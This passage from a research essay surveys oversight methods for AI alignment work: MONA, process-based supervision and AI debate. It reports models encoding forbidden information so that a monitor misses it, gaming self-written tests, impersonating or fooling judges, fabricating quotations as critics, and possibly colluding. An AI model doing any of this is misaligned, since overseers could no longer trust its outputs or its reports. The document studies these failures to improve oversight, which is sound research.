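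An obvious reply is to judge the whole plan as well as its steps. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a grader for laboratory protocols that marks every step and also gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. This is sensible, but the overall verdict is again an approval reward, with the weaknesses that step grading was meant to avoid. A more promising version grades the connections between steps as steps themselves. A developer could require every plan to state what would have to be true for its conclusion to follow, and have the judge mark each of those statements. That would work for plan A, but someone has to know which statements to require, because a model that divides up its own work can leave out a statement that would count against its plan.

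### Rewarding one step at a time

Even when each step is scored separately, ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with both its own reward and the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking early step because it makes a high score easier to get later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to stop this. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and the method works as follows:

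1. The model takes a step, such as writing the tests that a program will have to pass.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. Training adjusts how the model takes that step, using only this approval and any immediate reward.
4. The model takes the next step, which training treats as a separate task. Nothing it earns there counts toward the earlier step.

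If r is the immediate reward and a is the overseer's approval, the two methods value step i differently:

ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

The model can still carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer, so the model learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, reviewed made-up loan applications in two steps. It summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They didn't want the model to use nationality, so a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. A model that obeys can average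 at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

whereas a model that uses nationality can reach 1.

Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score with almost no penalties. The model had learned to pass nationality from the first step to the second through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described her debt as very low relative to her income. For an English woman with identical finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor saw both summaries in full but didn't detect that their tone encoded nationality.

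A coded summary added no reward in the first step, but it raised the expected reward in the second from 0.4 to as much as 1. Ordinary training credited that gain of up to 0.6 to the summary. Under MONA, the summary's reward came only from the monitor, which scored coded and neutral summaries the same, so using the code didn't increase the reward. Both models had the same monitor and the same rewards. The one trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its score.

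In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still used the code. The monitor therefore did not cause the model to hide nationality. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before training began.

A second experiment is closer to research, because the model helped create the standard for its own work. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. When the task was to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the problems, the MONA model earned less reward in training but did better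 on tests it hadn't written. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers so that training would have something to improve.

An automated alignment researcher could do something similar over several weeks. Suppose it designs an honesty test and later trains a model to pass it. The overseer gives a strict test 0.8 and a lenient one 0.7, and the trained model later earns 0.5 on the strict test or 0.9 on the lenient one. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the lenient test by 1.6 to 1.3. MONA rewards the design using only the overseer's score, so it favours the strict test by 0.8 to 0.7. This protects against one of Bowkis and colleagues' worries, that agents will come to design the measures of their own progress.

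But if the model can describe the lenient test well enough to get 0.85 for it, MONA favours the lenient test too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the incentive to influence later rewards but not the incentive to influence approval of the current step, for instance by making a rater believe the step will turn out well. They say it can't solve sycophancy. A 1,000-word plan that a model writes in one go, like those in Ye and Benton's training, is a single step, so MONA doesn't change how training on its rating works.

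### Smaller steps and better-informed overseers

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Such a unit exists for much of a research project, because an expert can check a dataset, a control or a statistical test. There may be no such unit for the claim that a method will work on a far more capable system. An expert can divide that claim into smaller ones and still find that at least one of them is hard to evaluate.

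The other option is to give the overseer more help. Approval can come from a large research effort or from a prediction market, where traders bet on how useful a step will be. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in the loan experiment might notice the code in a summary, correctly predict a high score, and so drive up approval for the behaviour the developer didn't want. A panel that forecasts whether reviewers will like an alignment proposal would make the same mistake, so the developer has to ask the panel whether the method will work.

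The problem also returns if actual results determine the approval. When the researchers rewarded a summary according to the decision an untrained copy of the model made after reading it, the model learned to sway the copy through the summary's tone. So a developer who runs a sample of plans to check the judges would have to keep those results out of the rewards for the steps that produced them.

### How much ability the method gives up

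Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a system trained this way could accomplish much. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), he asks the reader to imagine writing each email believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that a boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. The writer wouldn't care what happens to the project, so all the direction would have to come from the boss, who hasn't been doing the work.

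Byrnes gives the example of an AI designing an aircraft that proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This might be an excellent question, but to reward it properly, the auditor would have to recognise it as the one useful proposal among a thousand or a million that look similar, which could require redoing much of the project. Byrnes also expects to lose good moves that no human understands, like AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder.

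Farquhar and colleagues accept the second loss in exchange for safety, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. They partly address the first loss with a theorem. If the approval for a step equals the reward an expert could expect by taking over after it, a model that always picks the best-rated step does at least as well as the expert. This is because the expert's own choice is always among the options. But the theorem assumes that the overseer knows how good each step is, and Byrnes doubts this.

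Some mistakes can be corrected, though. A reply in the discussion of a companion post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, considers an AI that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu because the overseer wasn't paying attention. The overseer can approve going back at the next step, so the assistant is inefficient but still useful. This works when the overseer can see that something has gone wrong.

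Byrnes's objection is stronger for longer alignment research projects. An expert can judge a one-week plan from the plan itself, but by the third month of a project, much of the reason for the next experiment may be in the model's notes. Losing superhuman moves matters less in alignment research than in Go, because Leike's plan needs only a system about as good as human alignment researchers.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

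Feedback on reasoning assumes that the model uses the reasoning it writes down. In the discussion of Leike's 2022 plan, Wentworth objected that an AI may find it easier to fake a readable line of thought than to follow one. Uesato and colleagues likewise caution that a model's written steps needn't match its internal reasoning. The loan experiment is a small example, in which the summaries read like ordinary financial assessments but the decisions depended on something the summaries never mentioned.

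Faked steps are harmless where a reader can verify them. A proof can be valid however its author found it, and plan B's check is worth having even if the model thought of it for a reason other than the one it gave. The objection matters where the judge relies on the author's honesty, for example about why it chose one dataset over another or how many runs it discarded. Giving more marks for the written steps won't help in those cases.

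Carlsmith recommends also looking for evidence about the system that wrote the proposal, such as how it behaves on tasks where people know the answer and what interpretability research shows about its internals. He calls this process-focused evaluation, although it assesses the system rather than the steps it took. A commenter on the MONA post suggested that raters should also mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, with AI debaters pointing out dubious steps. That would make it harder for the system to hide bad reasoning, but would further reduce its ability.

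Byrnes expects persuasion to develop gradually under this kind of training. The model would begin by explaining why each step is worthwhile, since auditors reward clear explanations. Its explanations would become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false wherever the auditors couldn't check. He still considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. He also leans toward accepting the argument of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that a habit of making steps look better than they are won't by itself lead to an AI catastrophe. That is plausible for most engineering, where an oversold component fails when someone tests it, but people might deploy an AI system because of an oversold argument that it is safe.

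## Whether adversarial critique removes the incentive to persuade

An expert who misses a false explanation might still recognize the error if someone else pointed it out. A developer could therefore train a second model as a critic and reward it whenever the judge rejects a proposal. A convincing but wrong proposal would give the critic a flaw to expose, so persuasiveness alone would no longer be rewarded. Leike hoped this kind of AI help would make people reliable judges.

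The method depends on a true criticism being easier to defend before the judge than a false one. Suppose that without a critic the judge approves right proposals with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. The critic then defeats a share s of the right proposals that the judge would have approved, and a share t of the wrong ones. By being right instead of wrong, the proposer (the model that writes the proposals) raises its chance of approval by

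a(1 − s) − f(1 − t)

The table uses invented values, with a at 80% and f at 65%.

| Critic | Right proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Defeats 10% of right proposals and 60% of wrong ones | 72% | 26% | 46 points |
| Defeats 50% of both | 40% | 32.5% | 7.5 points |

If false objections work as well as true ones, the critic makes the judge stricter but gives the proposer less reason to be right.

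### A debate about plan A

Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this idea into a training method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue opposite sides, a judge picks the winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. Each debater can press on a single weak point, so the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it. A debate about plan A, the polished plan for the chatbot experiment, might go like this:

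1. The proposer presents the plan and claims that any difference in the chatbot's behaviour will show that it recognised a test.
2. The critic objects that the test prompts come from a benchmark and the ordinary prompts from chat logs, so the two sets may differ in style.
3. The proposer answers that the two sets are comparable.
4. The critic claims that the first 20 benchmark prompts average 150 words and the first 20 logged prompts average 30.
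5. The judge counts the words and rules for the critic.

The judge only had to count words and did not have to think of the missing check. A proposer that expects this exchange does better to write plan B, which includes the check. If the critic raises the same objection to plan B, the proposer can point to the check and the judge can confirm it is there.

The exchange is less useful if plan A also includes the claim that its result will hold for next year's model. The critic can deny this, and both sides can move on to narrower claims, but they may never reach one that the judge can check directly.

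In theory, debate lets a judge who has time for only a short check settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to read. The original proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

### Critique as help for a judge

A developer can show critiques to a judge without training any model on the verdicts, and much of the early research tested this use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two such studies, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), which found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so critics may improve only as fast as the outputs become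 harder to criticise.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't read. According to the abstract, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for a simple baseline, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at finding the truth, as the theory of debate predicts.

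However, the judges may have gained mainly from seeing quotations they couldn't otherwise read. Another 2024 study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also gave weak judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic without hiding anything from them. Debate's advantage over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, was smaller on these problems than on tasks where the judge couldn't read the passage, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An expert who reads an alignment proposal can usually see the whole plan, as the judges could with these problems.

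Elasky and colleagues studied what separates the successes from the failures. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and paired a stronger model with a weaker judge in five combinations. The stronger model wrote a solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer incorrect solutions. Its false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

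The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. For alignment proposals, the first condition is harder to test, because comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's requires proposals whose quality someone already knows.

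People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew. About half started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one side, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

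An accuracy of 57.6% is still low, since guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These mixed results are a problem for a developer who can't afford human judges for every proposal in training and must use models for most.

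### Critique as a training reward

Training puts much more pressure on the judge, because its mistakes affect what both the proposer and the critic learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human judge.) One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles, solving a competition mathematics problem as proposer and objecting to the solution as critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train one run for comparison.

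| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

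Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer didn't learn to do this when trained with a critic, though it still took shortcuts.

Some of the steadiness may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so it had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak. The comparison rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers.

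Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions, as is common in RLHF, the proposer learned to exploit it faster. When the proposer wrote short numbered steps, the peak was lower and the later decline was faster. The judge still gave one verdict on the final answer, so the second result isn't direct evidence against grading each step, but it suggests that a tidier layout doesn't protect a judge from exploitation.

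A rebuttal from the proposer helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Training with both a critique and a rebuttal then reached nearly the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, which involved no training.

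### Critics that win with false objections

The critic's reward rises whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if it is correct. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of training with debate. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words.

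Within those limits, the critic pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the judge was weakened, the critic often fabricated quotations. In some runs, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. After training, it behaved just as it did when told to argue against every solution, so the reward had overridden the prompt.

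In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton answer that false objections are tolerable. The developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the proposer's first answer, so the critic can behave like a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. As some evidence for this view, Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

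Adversarial critique can remove the incentive to persuade only if right proposals survive criticism more often than wrong ones. A critic that defeats nearly every proposal leaves the proposer with little to learn from, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in the runs without a word limit. They also worry that the limit keeps the critic from making substantive points. A critic can say in 150 words that two sets of prompts differ in length, but explaining why a result on small models won't carry over to large ones may take much more.

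Rewarding the critic for honesty requires knowing the truth, so Kenton and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Either way, the model found recognising the truth easier than getting the judge to accept it, even on problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones on problems without definite answers.

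### A panel that could see the published answer

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) used several judging models to train a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, which are closer to alignment proposals than mathematics problems are. The model received questions extracted from papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences and proposed a method for answering each one. An idea earned 1 if the judges decided that it matched the paper's core method, and 0 otherwise.

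A single judging model was easy to fool. It read the research question, the paper's abstract and the proposed idea. The trained model learned to write an empty placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", in place of the idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and then compared it with the abstract. The two matched, so the trained model received full reward without proposing an idea.

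Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with a panel of three copies of one model. Two analysts break the idea and the abstract into methodological parts and challenge each other's comparisons. An evaluator then reads the exchange and decides. To test the panel, seven experts labelled 177 ideas, including some that had exploited earlier judges. Precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, rose from 0.85 with the single judge to 1.00 with the panel. Recall, the share of deserving ideas that received it, fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

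The published rates imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward. In an average run, the single judge rewarded about 27 of them and 5 undeserving ideas, while the panel rewarded about 17 and no undeserving ones. This is the trade-off that Leike argued for, but perfect precision on about 17 acceptances is weak evidence. Salimi and colleagues also compared more than 50 prompting strategies on the same 177 ideas, so the panel may do worse on new ones. Versions with two, four and six analysts all had a precision of 1.00, but one with three had 0.962.

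The panel is also less adversarial than the title suggests. An earlier version had a dedicated critic, which the researchers dropped because the second analyst supplied enough scrutiny. Adding another critic and analyst to that earlier version lowered recall to 0.20. No panel member was rewarded for defeating an idea, so the result supports careful comparison by several judges more than debate.

Above all, the panel could see the published answer, so it had to decide only whether two descriptions referred to the same method, not whether the method would work. A judge of a new alignment proposal has no published answer to compare it with. Matching also doesn't reward a good idea that differs from the published one. The 1.00 therefore doesn't indicate how often such a panel would approve a bad alignment proposal.

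Experts later rated ideas for 30 open questions with no published answers, but nobody carried out the ideas. On a five-point scale, the trained model's ideas scored higher than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and expected effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it picked as most novel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

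### Arguments too long to search

Plan A's flaw is easy to point out once someone notices it. *Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 after running debates between people on physics questions, describes a kind of argument whose flaw nobody can find. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, without knowing which they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

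Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a huge number that a standard test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself, because it has none below a certain size and none above that size. One of these two statements must be false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number, which is far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot this trick. But in their physics debates, they found no feature that reliably separated dishonest arguments of this kind from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

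Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If all 50 are sound, she has learned very little, because she would probably see the same result whether or not the argument contained a false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough that a few false steps wouldn't overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't rest on arguments of either kind.

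Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the true figure is higher or lower.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim.

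If an argument has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any particular one is unreasonable, so the dishonest argument loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without much more computing power than its opponent.

Some true arguments lose as well. The estimator can defeat any argument whose conclusion depends on small changes in the probabilities, so an honest prover needs a form of the argument that is stable under such changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable requirement when fuzzy human judgements support each step. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which came from how they had defined stability.

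Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, strengthen the guarantee so that it covers every question, not just the average one, and makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They imagine a research claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misrepresented, and a critic who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misrepresented paper. If the proposer says that only 50 do, a single misrepresented paper could change the answer, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case, the critic can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive.

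In general, the critic's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is 4. If the debate goes down through d levels of subclaims, the chance of reaching a false one that the judge can check is at least

1 / ρᵈ

With three levels and ρ at 4, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. Examining every branch would mean checking nearly a million subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better.

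Both proofs assume that the judge answers the final, simplest questions correctly. For a large software change, the final question might be which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. For a safety assessment, it might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the next system, and answering that is itself hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues grant that breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often the parts are easier to judge in alignment research.

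### Blind spots shared by the debaters

A critic can't expose a flaw that it doesn't recognise. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and critic were the same model, and the judge came from the same family. All five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings also stayed within one family. If the models' shared training data presents a mistaken theory as settled, the proposer will rely on it, the critic won't question it, and the debate will be about something else. The debate may even make matters worse by giving the judge the impression that the critic has checked the proposal thoroughly.

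Developers could use critics and judges from different companies, or add human critics. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that variety helps. When several copies of one model deliberated as a panel, those in the minority switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true. But models from different companies learn from much the same scientific literature, so variety helps less with errors that the whole field shares.

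Debate also assumes that both models are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose using debate to train models that don't yet collude, not to guard against models that might.

### Evidence that fails together

Even if debate settled every individual claim correctly, someone would still have to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods can't do this for a safety assessment. Debate typically treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the parts are true. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

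Debates about the ten papers that all rely on one theory could correctly settle what each paper shows on its own. But the judge still wouldn't know whether the chance of scheming was about 0.1% or about 5%, because that depends on whether the papers could all fail together.

One reply is that the critic can attack the assumption of independence, just as it attacked the assumption that plan A's two sets of prompts were comparable. This should work when the connection is visible, for instance when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Bowkis and colleagues expect other connections to be unknown to everyone involved. Three or more papers can also depend on one another even if every pair looks independent, so a critic that checks them in pairs would find nothing.

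The connections can also change. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new system that learns to influence its own training. Every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once, even if the judge was right to accept each of them when it was written.
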